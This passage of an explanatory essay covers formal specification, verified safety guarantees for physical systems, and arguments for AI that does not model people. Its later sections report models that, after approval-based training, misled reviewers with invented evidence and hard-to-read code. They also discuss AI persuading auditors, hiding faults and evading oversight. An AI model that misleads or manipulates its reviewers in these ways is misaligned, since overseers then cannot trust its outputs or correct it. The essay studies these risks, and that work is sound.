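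The intention may also be incomplete. Someone who asks for a sorted list may never have thought about the order of equal items, so the AI has no existing preference to discover. Writing a specification can be part of deciding what to ask. Repeated attempts to state Erdős problem 978 formally revealed that the question needed several extra conditions, and the wording on the website changed as a result.

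Autoformalisation also brings back the need for an AI to work out what people want, which formal specifications were supposed to remove. Karnofsky's first sketch of a tool contained a function for this. An AI that turns a loose request into a precise one has to do the same job, and it needs a good deal of knowledge about what people usually mean to do it well, even if the solver that receives the specification might not need that knowledge.

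### Finding the mistakes

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that help people audit both by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. As Fonseca and colleagues note, a specification is often shorter and simpler than the program it describes, so a person can read it more carefully.

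The simplest precaution is to work through examples. In Formal Conjectures, contributors are supposed to add small theorems about how each new definition should behave. The collection contains 2,752 such theorems, more than a third of the total. One might state that 3x + 5 has only odd coefficients, and anyone who tried to prove that from the faulty definition would have found the mistake immediately.

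For software, Fonseca and colleagues also test specifications with a tool that disables parts of a working program, for example by deleting a statement, and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may not require whatever the deleted part did. A developer could discover the omission in IronFleet this way without first thinking of duplicate requests. However, the method can reveal a missing requirement only if the program already meets it, so it would not help if the program's author had forgotten the requirement too.

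AI provers are good at finding mistakes of both kinds. DeepMind regularly has AlphaProof try to prove and disprove the statements in its collection, and when people inspect the successes, they mostly find misformalisations. A quick proof of a famous open problem is therefore a reason to read the statement again. This check works well in mathematics because people have some idea of how hard a problem should be. A company that asks for ordinary business software gets no such warning, because it expects the solver to succeed.

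A second specification, written independently, can catch errors in the first. If a prover shows that the two are equivalent, any error in one must also be in the other. If they differ, the prover may find an input and output that one accepts and the other rejects, and a person can decide which is right. The method gives little protection when both writers misunderstand the task in the same way, as might easily happen with two copies of one language model or two models trained on much the same text.

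It also matters who writes the statement and when, because a solver that writes its own specification can choose one it can meet. Using a statement that someone else published beforehand prevents this. *Formal Conjectures* gives several cases in which this helped. When OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, its Lean proof used the project's existing statement with only technical changes, such as different notation. Formal proofs of existing statements also confirmed two other major results that mathematicians had first announced informally.

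The same idea applies to definitions. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) confirms, up to a limit, that no three consecutive whole numbers are all "powerful", meaning that each is divisible by the square of every one of its prime factors. The paper copies the definition of "powerful" unchanged from Formal Conjectures, because readers would otherwise have to trust a translation between two definitions. It also proves that the full conjecture, as stated there, implies the paper's limited result. A reader who trusts the original statement therefore has good reason to think the new theorem is about the same thing.

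Each of these methods ends with a person deciding whether a formal statement means what it should. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), who used AI on Erdős's problems, hold that an expert still has to judge whether even a verified proof addresses the intended question. The best available measure of how well such judgement works is the audit of 100 statements, in which at least 14 were still unfaithful after specialists had reviewed them. The audit doesn't show how many more would have been unfaithful without the example theorems, the provers or the reviewers, so it gives little guidance on which precaution is worth the most effort.

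## Extending proofs from software to the physical world

When a tool returns a program that sorts a list, people can specify what they want by relating the program's outputs to its inputs. For a power station controller or a new drug molecule, they need to specify its effects when someone uses it. A proof about those effects needs a world model, a mathematical description of how an output changes its surroundings, and the proof applies to the real world only where that model is accurate. The environment E in Wing's notation must therefore cover physical processes such as the behavior of steam or blood chemistry, as well as networks and disks.

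### World models, specifications and verifiers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a framework for proofs of this kind, with three components. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the output meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate.

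Suppose an AI proposes a schedule for the pumps in a city's water supply. The world model takes the schedule and returns the water levels that might follow, with their probabilities. The specification defines which results are harmful, such as an empty reservoir. The verifier calculates an upper limit on the probability of those results. If the limit is low enough, the schedule is used. Otherwise, the AI has to propose another.

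For an output x, such a guarantee can be written as

P(harm | x, M) ≤ ε for every model M in the set 𝓜

Here ε is the highest acceptable probability of harm, which the paper says society should ideally choose through collective deliberation. If ε is 0, the verifier has to prove that harm cannot happen in the model. The framework allows a set of models because engineers may not know the exact probabilities. If they know only that a pump fails on 1 to 3 days in every 10,000, the set includes every rate in that range, and the bound has to hold for the worst of them.

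The definition also allows weaker guarantees, such as an estimate that would converge on the right answer given unlimited computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where people know how much a finite search has missed. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated attempts to make a system fail are levels 4 and 5.

World models have their own scale, from 0 to 5. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model. At level 4, the model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, so it may leave out detail but never rules out anything those laws allow. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification covers every possible world. The earlier function f, which returns the larger of two numbers,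 is at this level because its result is correct regardless of what the physical world is like.

Proofs about most physical systems will need a model that could be wrong, and small chances of error add up over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a proof covering n steps shows that the system stays safe throughout with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With one step a minute and δ equal to 1 in 10,000, this lower bound falls to about 87 percent after a single day.

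### How much a safety specification can cover

The paper ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if people could implement them. The examples in the right-hand column below are approximate placements, not the paper's own.

| Level | Safety specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An image classifier trained only for accuracy |
| 1 | A pool of people judges the system | Testers trying out a chatbot before release |
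| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can look inside | An AI that checks a chatbot's replies against written principles |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | A drone that must stay inside a marked area; seL4's separation of programs |
| 4 | Formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some concepts | A car that must keep its distance from anything a network classifies as a pedestrian |
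| 5 | Specifications that AI assembles from parts, all audited by people | A verified replacement for old software, with AI-drafted requirements |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A full formal statement of safe and lawful driving |
| 7 | A specification that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts" | None |

Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write level 3 specifications. They can define a collision as two objects occupying the same space, and a drone's permitted area by its coordinates. But Dalrymple and colleagues say that specifying safety becomes "increasingly difficult as AI systems operate in increasingly general and open-ended settings".

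Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who receives it and the circumstances in which they follow it, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

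The paper offers a formal definition of harm as a starting point. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. If a drug causes a stroke in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, giving them the drug was harmful. However, someone has to choose the default and assign a value to every outcome, which the paper says would be a challenge in a complex world model.

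Engineers could replace harm with something easier to measure, but that would open a specification gap, which is harder to close here than in mathematics. A mathematician can test a definition on a few examples, but no short list of examples covers the ways advice can go wrong. Engineers therefore can't move up the levels just by writing more rules. Levels 3 and 6 both use hand-written formal rules, but at level 6 someone must also know that the rules leave nothing important out.

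### Keeping a heater within a temperature band

A level 3 specification can still give useful guarantees about a physical system that people understand only roughly. Suppose a room has to stay between 18 and 22 °C. Once an hour, a controller reads the temperature T and chooses h, the number of degrees by which the heater will warm the room over the next hour. The room also loses ℓ degrees in that time. The engineers can't predict ℓ exactly because it depends on the weather, but they are confident that it lies between a and b. After an hour, the temperature is

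T′ = T + h − ℓ

(Assume that the heating and the loss are steady, so the temperature moves directly from T to T′.)

The room must not get too cold if the loss is as large as possible, or too hot if the loss is as small as possible:

T + h − b ≥ 18

T + h − a ≤ 22

The controller may therefore choose any h from 18 − T + b to 22 − T + a. The width of this range is 4 − (b − a), which is the width of the temperature band minus the width of the uncertainty about heat loss. If the room is now at 20 °C, the choices are:

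| Heat loss, degrees per hour | Permitted heating, degrees per hour | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 0 to 4 | 2 only | 0 |
| 0 to 5 | None | No safe choice |

Each interval contains the one above it. A setting that is safe for every loss between 0 and 4 is also safe for every loss between 1 and 3, so engineers who are unsure can widen the interval without making the proof wrong. A model that allows everything that can happen, and perhaps some things that can't, is called a sound over-approximation.

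Widening the interval makes the heater less useful. Suppose electricity is expensive this hour and the household wants to heat as little as possible. With the narrowest interval, the controller can add as little as half a degree, but with a loss of 0 to 4 it must add at least two degrees, which takes four times as much heat. With a loss of 0 to 5, the checker must reject every setting, although many would keep the room comfortable on an ordinary day.

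An interval that is too narrow is more dangerous. If the engineers assume a loss of 1 to 3 degrees, the controller may add one degree when the room is at 20 °C. If someone then opens a window and the room loses six degrees, it falls to 15 °C. The proof was valid, but it relied on a model that didn't include open windows.

For losses of 1 to 3 degrees, there is also a simple rule that works indefinitely. If the controller always adds 22 − T degrees, the next temperature is 22 − ℓ, which lies between 19 and 21. The room is still inside the band, so the same argument applies to the next hour and to every hour after that. (The heater must be able to add up to four degrees an hour.)

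This argument depends on the hourly readings. If the controller had to fix its whole schedule in advance, the uncertainty would grow by two degrees every hour. It would fill the four-degree band after two hours and exceed it after three, so no schedule longer than two hours could be proved safe.

### Models of physics and biology

Critics doubt that anyone can extend the example from a room to a living cell or a city. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replied to them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She considered two critiques the most substantive: Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool.

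Dickson's basic objection was that proofs apply to systems of symbols and cannot directly establish anything about the world. For instance, engineers verified software for the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing, because a short circuit could still have ended the mission. Dickson thought people would get guarantees only about simplified and uncertain representations of physical systems.

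Ammann agreed that the guarantees are about a model, but argued that the model has to be sound, not complete. It can leave a temperature unspecified as long as it correctly bounds that temperature below 50. The heater example supports her, since the engineers can prove that the room stays within its band without ever learning the true heat loss. Dickson was right that the model would be approximate, but an approximate model can still support a valid guarantee.

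Her reply doesn't show that people can build sound models of much more complicated systems. Even for the heater, the engineers' confidence that the loss never exceeds three degrees comes from measurements and weather records, and no proof checker can confirm that limit. Hatfield-Dodds made this point about the whole framework. He thinks it moves the problem into the world model, and someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers studied the possible threats directly.

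Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and other experts can challenge them. This is an advantage, but writing the assumptions down doesn't make them true.

They also argued that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because the AI might have a good model that people cannot read, or might be good at reaching its goals without being able to put a reliable bound on every side effect.

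The dispute is clearest in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that would verify, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Dickson objected that predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the whole human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds said a similar proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

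Ammann's answer was to prove something easier, which would not require predicting the course of an illness. To show that a virus cannot infect people, researchers would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. Like assuming a wider range of heat loss, this test errs on the side of caution. Ammann acknowledged that it would also forbid some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

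This greatly reduces the amount of simulation needed, but the test is sound only if it covers every way a sequence could do harm. A test that considered only the proteins on a cell's surface could pass an influenza virus, because influenza viruses attach to sugars there. A gene for a toxin could make a bacterium dangerous without any virus. Researchers can add these cases to the test, but they would need good reason to believe that no others remain.

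Omohundro gave a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. He said that he and Tegmark had in mind a synthesis machine that provably makes only sequences on an approved list, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board. They had never proposed judging automatically whether a sequence was safe. The proof would concern the machine and whether anyone could tamper with it, and would need no model of the human body. This largely answers the objection to their proposal, although researchers could not make a new sequence until the board had approved it. It doesn't answer the objection to the AI that Dalrymple and colleagues suggested, which would have to assess unfamiliar sequences itself.

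AI may help people build the models. Dickson accepted that AI would speed up proofs but thought the hardest work was modelling and specification, where he saw less evidence of progress. Ammann expected AI assistants to suggest parts of a model for people to audit. Advances in theorem proving since then don't settle this disagreement, because a prover can show what follows from a model of a cell without detecting that the model omits something.

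### Measurements, probabilities and time

Even a perfect model needs to start from the current state of the world. Dickson argued that verifiers would need detailed and complete data on these initial conditions, and that such data are often expensive or impossible to collect. Ammann replied that this would be true if the model had to make exact predictions, but that a guarantee may need only a limit on some quantity.

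In the heater example, incomplete data narrows the controller's options. Suppose the thermometer can be wrong by half a degree in either direction, so when it reads 20 °C, the room may be anywhere from 19.5 to 20.5 °C. With a heat loss of 1 to 3 degrees, the permitted heating shrinks from 1–3 degrees to 1.5–2.5 degrees. This halves the controller's range, but the proof still works.

Ammann's reply works for systems like this, but not for systems in which small errors grow quickly. If an initial error of 0.1 degrees doubled every day, it would reach 6.4 degrees after six days, and a four-degree band would be far too narrow. She accepted this limit, saying that the approach suits areas that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. She thought it unsuitable for chatbots, or for problems that depend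 on what particular individuals do.

Dickson also criticised the strength of the promised guarantees. He thought rough estimates of failure rates would be reasonable, but he understood the framework's supporters to claim they could prove a failure rate of zero for complex physical systems. Ammann called this a false choice. A verifier can prove that a temperature has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding some limit, which is weaker than proving that it never will but stronger than an estimate.

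The framework's definition supports her, since it allows such bounds. But a proved bound of 1 percent is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, but nobody has a comparable record of how often an advanced AI finds an unforeseen way to misuse a chemical plant. Past failure rates are also a poor guide when a solver searches for gaps in the model. It is then safer to allow for anything the model cannot rule out, as the heater's controller does with heat loss, although the verifier will reject more outputs.

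Dickson also objected that any guarantees would cover only short periods. Ammann responded with a design called a black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup that can return the system to safety. The verifier checks only a couple of steps ahead to confirm that the backup could still take over, and switches to the backup if it could not. In the heated room, a solver could propose any setting, and the controller could use the rule 22 − T whenever the proposal failed the check.

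This answers the objection for systems that have a safe state and a reliable way to reach it. A heater can go back to a simple rule, and a car can usually pull over. But a backup controller cannot undo the release of a virus or the publication of a dangerous chemical recipe.

Ammann also wanted monitors to compare the running system with the model's predictions and trigger the backup if the two disagreed. Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that this was an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. He called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations could be both sound and informative, and asked for a demonstration.

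His point about monitors is too strong. The guarantee holds only if the model is correct, and a monitor can reveal that it isn't. In the heated room, a monitor would detect the temperature falling faster than three degrees an hour. It might do so too late if it took readings too rarely, and it would miss any problem that its sensors didn't measure. His broader claim is also too strong for simple systems, since the heater has a model that is sound and informative. But the reply offered no comparable working example for the advanced AI systems that the framework is meant to contain. One of the reply's illustrations was a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Ammann acknowledged that this approximation had no proven limit on its error.

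Any physical device might also differ from the one described in the proof. Dickson asked how people would know that theirs had no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggested tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system. These would help against someone who swapped the software or opened the case. But they would not reveal that an electrician had connected the heater incorrectly, so people would still need to inspect and test the device.

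### Verifying neural networks that control machines

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is far more than formal verification tools could usefully handle. Ammann largely agreed, but pointed out that the framework doesn't require anyone to verify a large model. The heater's checker, for example, only has to compare the proposed setting with two limits, whether a thermostat or a huge neural network proposed it.

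That answer works when a checker can examine each output before it takes effect. When a neural network controls a machine directly, engineers have to verify the network and the machine together. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines this problem formally by specifying the possible starting states, the possible disturbances, the machine's laws of motion, the controlling network and the states that are unsafe at each step. The verifier calculates a set that contains every state the machine could reach and checks that it includes no unsafe ones.

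Engineers can verify only small networks this way. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), calculations of reachable states are limited to controllers with hundreds of neurons. As a network grows, the calculated set of reachable states becomes much larger than the true one, until it includes unsafe states that the machine could never reach. This reduces usefulness as in the heater example, except that the uncertainty comes from the calculation rather than the weather. The paper calls direct verification of motion planners with millions of neurons intractable. In its solution, the large planner proposes a path and a small, verified controller follows it safely.

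Verification tools keep improving. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs, divides difficult cases into smaller ones and checks many of them in parallel on graphics processors. It scales much better than older general-purpose solvers. But exact verification can still be difficult to scale to deeper networks and to systems with many variables, according to Harapanahalli and Coogan in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026). They train the controller together with the mathematical evidence for its good behaviour to make the result easier to verify.

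*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, explains that tools which follow the network and the machine step by step can cover only a limited period, because their approximation errors accumulate. One way to avoid this limit is similar to the argument for the heater. Researchers first prove that a range of actions keeps the system safe indefinitely, then verify that the network always chooses an action within that range. They have demonstrated the method on benchmarks for aircraft collision avoidance.

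Hatfield-Dodds's remaining technical objection is that computers store most numbers in neural networks with limited precision, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply to the network that actually runs. In the usual 64-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1. Ammann's reply didn't address this objection. Verifiers can treat rounding errors in a small controller as one more interval of uncertainty, which makes the result slightly more cautious. For a model with billions of parameters, the rounding errors would add to a calculation that is already infeasible.

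*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the largest AI systems. An international group of researchers wrote it, drawing on a conference of more than 100 participants, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It lists guaranteed safety by design as a research priority, but says that current models and methods don't allow strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. It adds that formal verification could help prove that AI-written code, or the software that contains an AI, meets a precise specification.

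*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same division for machines controlled with the help of large general-purpose models. It calls verifying an entire model problematic, partly because the properties that matter for safety usually depend on how the model interacts with sensors, planning software and the machine itself. It recommends that engineers instead restrict and verify how the rest of the system uses the model's outputs.

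## Why some researchers want AI that does not model people

However well a checker works, people still choose what to specify, look at the result and decide whether to build it. An AI that understood those people could influence their decisions, on purpose or because training had rewarded it for winning their approval. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to build AI systems that know a lot about physics or engineering but very little about people.

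### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed such a system on Arbital, a website he helped set up to explain mathematics and AI safety. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as an AI whose designers have stopped it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that pursues a series of limited goals set by its user. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who worked when scientists frowned on discussing what went on inside people's heads. Such an AI might model how quickly crowds leave a building, but it could not work out which argument would persuade a particular programmer.

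A genie acts on the world, so it isn't a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but designers could restrict a tool in the same way. Yudkowsky hoped the restriction would ease several problems. An AI that didn't understand its programmers would find it hard to deceive or manipulate them. It would not simulate people in so much detail that the simulations could suffer. If it was also kept from modeling its own mind, it would have more trouble redesigning itself. It would not reason about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. Yet it could become extremely good at understanding materials and machines, which he thought was enough for some very important achievements.

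Designers would have trouble enforcing the restriction. They would need to notice every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model things people partly affect, such as road traffic or the price of steel. Human monitors could instead approve each subject before the AI began to study it, but this would require constant vigilance, especially if the AI requested a new subject every second.

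In a comment on Arbital, Paul Christiano doubted that the restriction would make a safe AI much easier to build. He found it hard to imagine designers who could more or less control an AI only until it started thinking about people. He thought such a failure would reveal something deeply wrong with the system, which would probably cause harm in some other way. This is a good objection if the worry is an AI that wants to harm people and lacks only the knowledge to do so. It applies less to a system with no hostile aims that has learned to produce whatever its reviewers approve, which is the case Kumar and Garrabrant put first.

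### Audits by reviewers the tool understands

*Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers don't fully trust it, so they first run it in isolation on data for an invented city, then on stranger data to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable, and the AI supplies arguments and measurements in their favour. The engineers must then decide whether to use the AI for the real city.

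Kumar and Garrabrant think the engineers should trust the designs more if the AI has no model of humans. Suppose reviewers always check the average waiting time but rarely ask what happens when a tunnel floods. An AI with no model of the reviewers may still produce a design that fails in a flood, but it can't direct its faults to places they don't check. An AI that has learned what reviewers approve of will tend to spend money on reducing waiting times and save it on drainage, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

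They compare this to teaching to the test. Students who study only past papers can get the same exam mark as students who know the subject much better, which makes the mark a less reliable measure of knowledge. Similarly, the more an AI's output depends on information about its reviewers, the less independent their audit of it is.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a tool that doesn't model its reviewers produces 1,000 designs, and 100 of them are good. The reviewers pass 90 percent of the good designs and 5 percent of the bad ones. A second tool also produces 100 good designs out of 1,000, but it models the reviewers and gets 60 percent of its bad designs past them.

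| | Tool that doesn't model reviewers | Tool that models reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs passed | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Bad designs passed | 45 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| All designs passed | 135 | 630 |
| Chance that a passed design is good | 67% | 14% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds that a passed design is good = odds that any design is good × (share of good designs passed ÷ share of bad designs passed)

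If the tool doesn't model its reviewers, their approval multiplies the odds that a design is good by 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 1. If it does model them, their approval multiplies the odds by only 1.5. About 57 percent of its designs (odds of 4 to 3) would then have to be good before review for approved designs to reach the same 2 to 1 odds.

A tool that models people would have more information about what makes a transit system safe and pleasant to use, so its designs could be much better before any audit. If 80 percent of them were good, then even with the weaker audit, a design that passed would be good 86 percent of the time. Shah made a similar point in his 2019 reply. He agreed that making audits less independent would increase the risk, other things being equal, but he thought this mattered far less than getting the AI's design right.

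However, the engineers might not be able to tell how good the tool was. In the table, reviewers pass 63 percent of the designs from the tool that models them and only 13.5 percent of those from the other tool, so the more misleading tool looks much better. A tool would have the same 63 percent pass rate if 68 percent of its designs were good and reviewers passed only 5 percent of the bad ones. To tell which kind of tool they had, the engineers would need evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgement, such as the performance of a line they had already built.

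Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. When engineers find a flaw, they adjust the AI and try again, so over many rounds they select for designs whose flaws they miss. If 20 versions each produced a bad design with a 5 percent chance of passing review, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one passed. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure within a system that models its reviewers, partly because it operates less often.

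A formal specification avoids this problem for any requirement it covers, such as a rule that two trains can never occupy the same section of track, because knowing about the engineers doesn't help a solver get past the checker. But people still have to judge the rest of the design, and a solver that modelled them could exploit their part of the audit.

### Experiments on misled reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval can make a model's errors harder to catch. They did not tell the models to mislead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the original model so that its outputs score well.

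In one task, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The reviewers were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, and they measured how often reviewers accepted wrong ones using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

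| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted approval of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, reviewers approved more outputs, although the models were barely more accurate. On the reading task, the model became better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. On the coding task, the model's programs became harder to read, so reviewers relied on a few tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set.

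These increases are smaller than the jump from 5 to 60 percent in the transit example, but the reviewers were also much easier to fool from the start. The models misled them far less when the researchers rewarded correct answers, or programs that passed all the tests. This is encouraging for formally specified tools, because a solver whose reward comes from a proof checker gets no reward for impressing people.

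Other researchers dispute the main finding. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy for the models to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims. But they call their evidence "not comprehensive", so the effect might still appear in the experiments they didn't correct. They also doubt that much can be learned from the study about standard RLHF, which uses feedback from annotators instead of users.

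Some separate evidence suggests that training for approval encourages misleading language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of responses with the highest rating by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. It also made the model use more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and selectively chosen truths. On a test of political neutrality, these increases ranged from about 4 to 10 percent. These last figures count misleading statements, so they don't show how many readers believed them.

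More recent AI systems are good at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. In one experiment, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's opinions on British policy questions. The debaters chose the questions themselves and averaged eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

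In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by less than 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could also persuade the people who audit it. Their participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. A professional auditor with time to check the claims should do better than someone answering an online survey. The effects on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after a conversation with an AI to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but an auditor could approve a design before the effects faded.

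The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that the AI's advantage came more from the volume of information than from any special insight into the listener.

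If so, engineers could protect an audit by limiting what a tool may output. A solver that returns only a design and a machine-checkable proof has much less opportunity to persuade them than one that adds pages of argument. It could still hide faults in the design itself, which is roughly what happened with the unreadable programs.

None of these experiments compared an AI that models people with one that doesn't. All the systems had learned from human writing, so the results can't show how much safer an audit would be if the AI knew less about its reviewers.

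### Bugs, threats and simulated minds

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about ordinary programming mistakes. Researchers might work out how to build a safe AI but implement the theory incorrectly, so it would be better if slightly wrong versions of the design were safe too. The two expected mistakes to do more damage when an AI's behaviour depends on what it knows about human preferences.

Suppose a bug makes a system built for one limited task pursue an objective without limit, and a second bug reverses the objective's sign. A system meant to solve puzzles would then try to leave them unsolved, while a system meant to maximize a detailed score of human well-being would seek out whatever people would hate most. An AI that pursued puzzles without limit might still do terrible harm by taking resources that people need, but it would not be aiming at their suffering.

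A good model of human psychology would also help a malfunctioning system hide its activities, guess which security flaws people had overlooked, or manipulate people directly. Threats are a danger even if the AI has the right values. If the AI knows what people care about and tries to protect those things, an outsider can demand concessions by threatening them. An extortionist would have much less to threaten if the AI's only goal were to prove theorems.

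These dangers are greatest for agents. If a sign error made a transit tool search for the worst design instead of the best, people could still reject the result. Manipulation is a danger even with a tool, because its users act on what it returns.

Kumar and Garrabrant gave two further reasons, both based on the idea that a system modelling human preferences might simulate something like a person. First, a sufficiently detailed model might share whatever makes people capable of suffering, in which case running it could be cruel, which Bostrom calls "mind crime". Second, an unexpected agent might develop inside the system. To predict people who plan and pursue goals, a system may search for a process that also plans and pursues goals, and that process could have aims that nobody chose. Kumar and Garrabrant thought human models made this second problem only slightly more likely.

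They did not consider their arguments decisive, and they acknowledged that an AI without human models would be harder to put to good use.

### Telling physics from psychology

In a discussion with Shah in February 2021, Garrabrant argued that overseers would find it easier to recognise unwanted thinking in a system that wasn't supposed to think about people at all. By then he thought this was the best reason to avoid human models, though the post had left it out.

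Suppose overseers can partly inspect the internal workings of an AI that solves physics problems. If the AI should never think about people, they only have to tell physics apart from psychology. If it is allowed to think about people, they have to tell honest thinking from manipulative thinking, and the two can look very similar. For instance, an AI has to predict what a reader will misunderstand both to explain a design clearly and to exploit the misunderstanding.

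Garrabrant thought 20 years of serious work might let overseers tell whether a superintelligent system was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system that was thinking about people was trying to manipulate them.

He compared one possible method to a check for racial bias in an AI that assesses borrowers. Engineers try to work out the applicant's race from the AI's internal signals just before it produces a credit score. Overseers could look for traces of human psychology in a similar way, although he said they would need a much better technique.

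Wen and colleagues ran a related experiment with a probe, a method for reading a model's internal signals. They adapted one that had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On their own model after RLHF, it did little better than guessing. This result weakly supports Garrabrant's pessimism about spotting misleading behaviour. The reported bugs may have affected the model, and a model that writes a wrong program may simply have made a mistake, leaving no dishonest thinking to detect. The experiment also didn't test whether a probe could separate physics from psychology, and Garrabrant's argument depends on that being feasible.

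Shah agreed that manipulation would be harder to detect in a system that models people, but he was much more optimistic that oversight would work well enough. Overseers could search a neural network for concepts related to deception, train it on cases designed to make it misbehave, and examine what it would have done in other circumstances. A strict ban on modeling people would also make some oversight harder, because an AI learns about people when they give it feedback on its reasoning.

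He raised another objection, about much more capable systems. He mostly accepted that an AI somewhat more intelligent than people would be safer if it knew little about them, because it would struggle to deceive them. But a far more intelligent system with goals of its own might want more resources, start investigating the outside world, and quickly learn about people. Its earlier ignorance would then offer no protection, whereas a system trained under close oversight might at least have learned to do what people wanted. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want people to rely on such systems forever.

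This objection depends on the system having goals and a way to learn about the world. A solver that works only on isolated mathematical tasks would have few ways to learn about people. It would lose that protection if someone gave it internet access to make it more useful.

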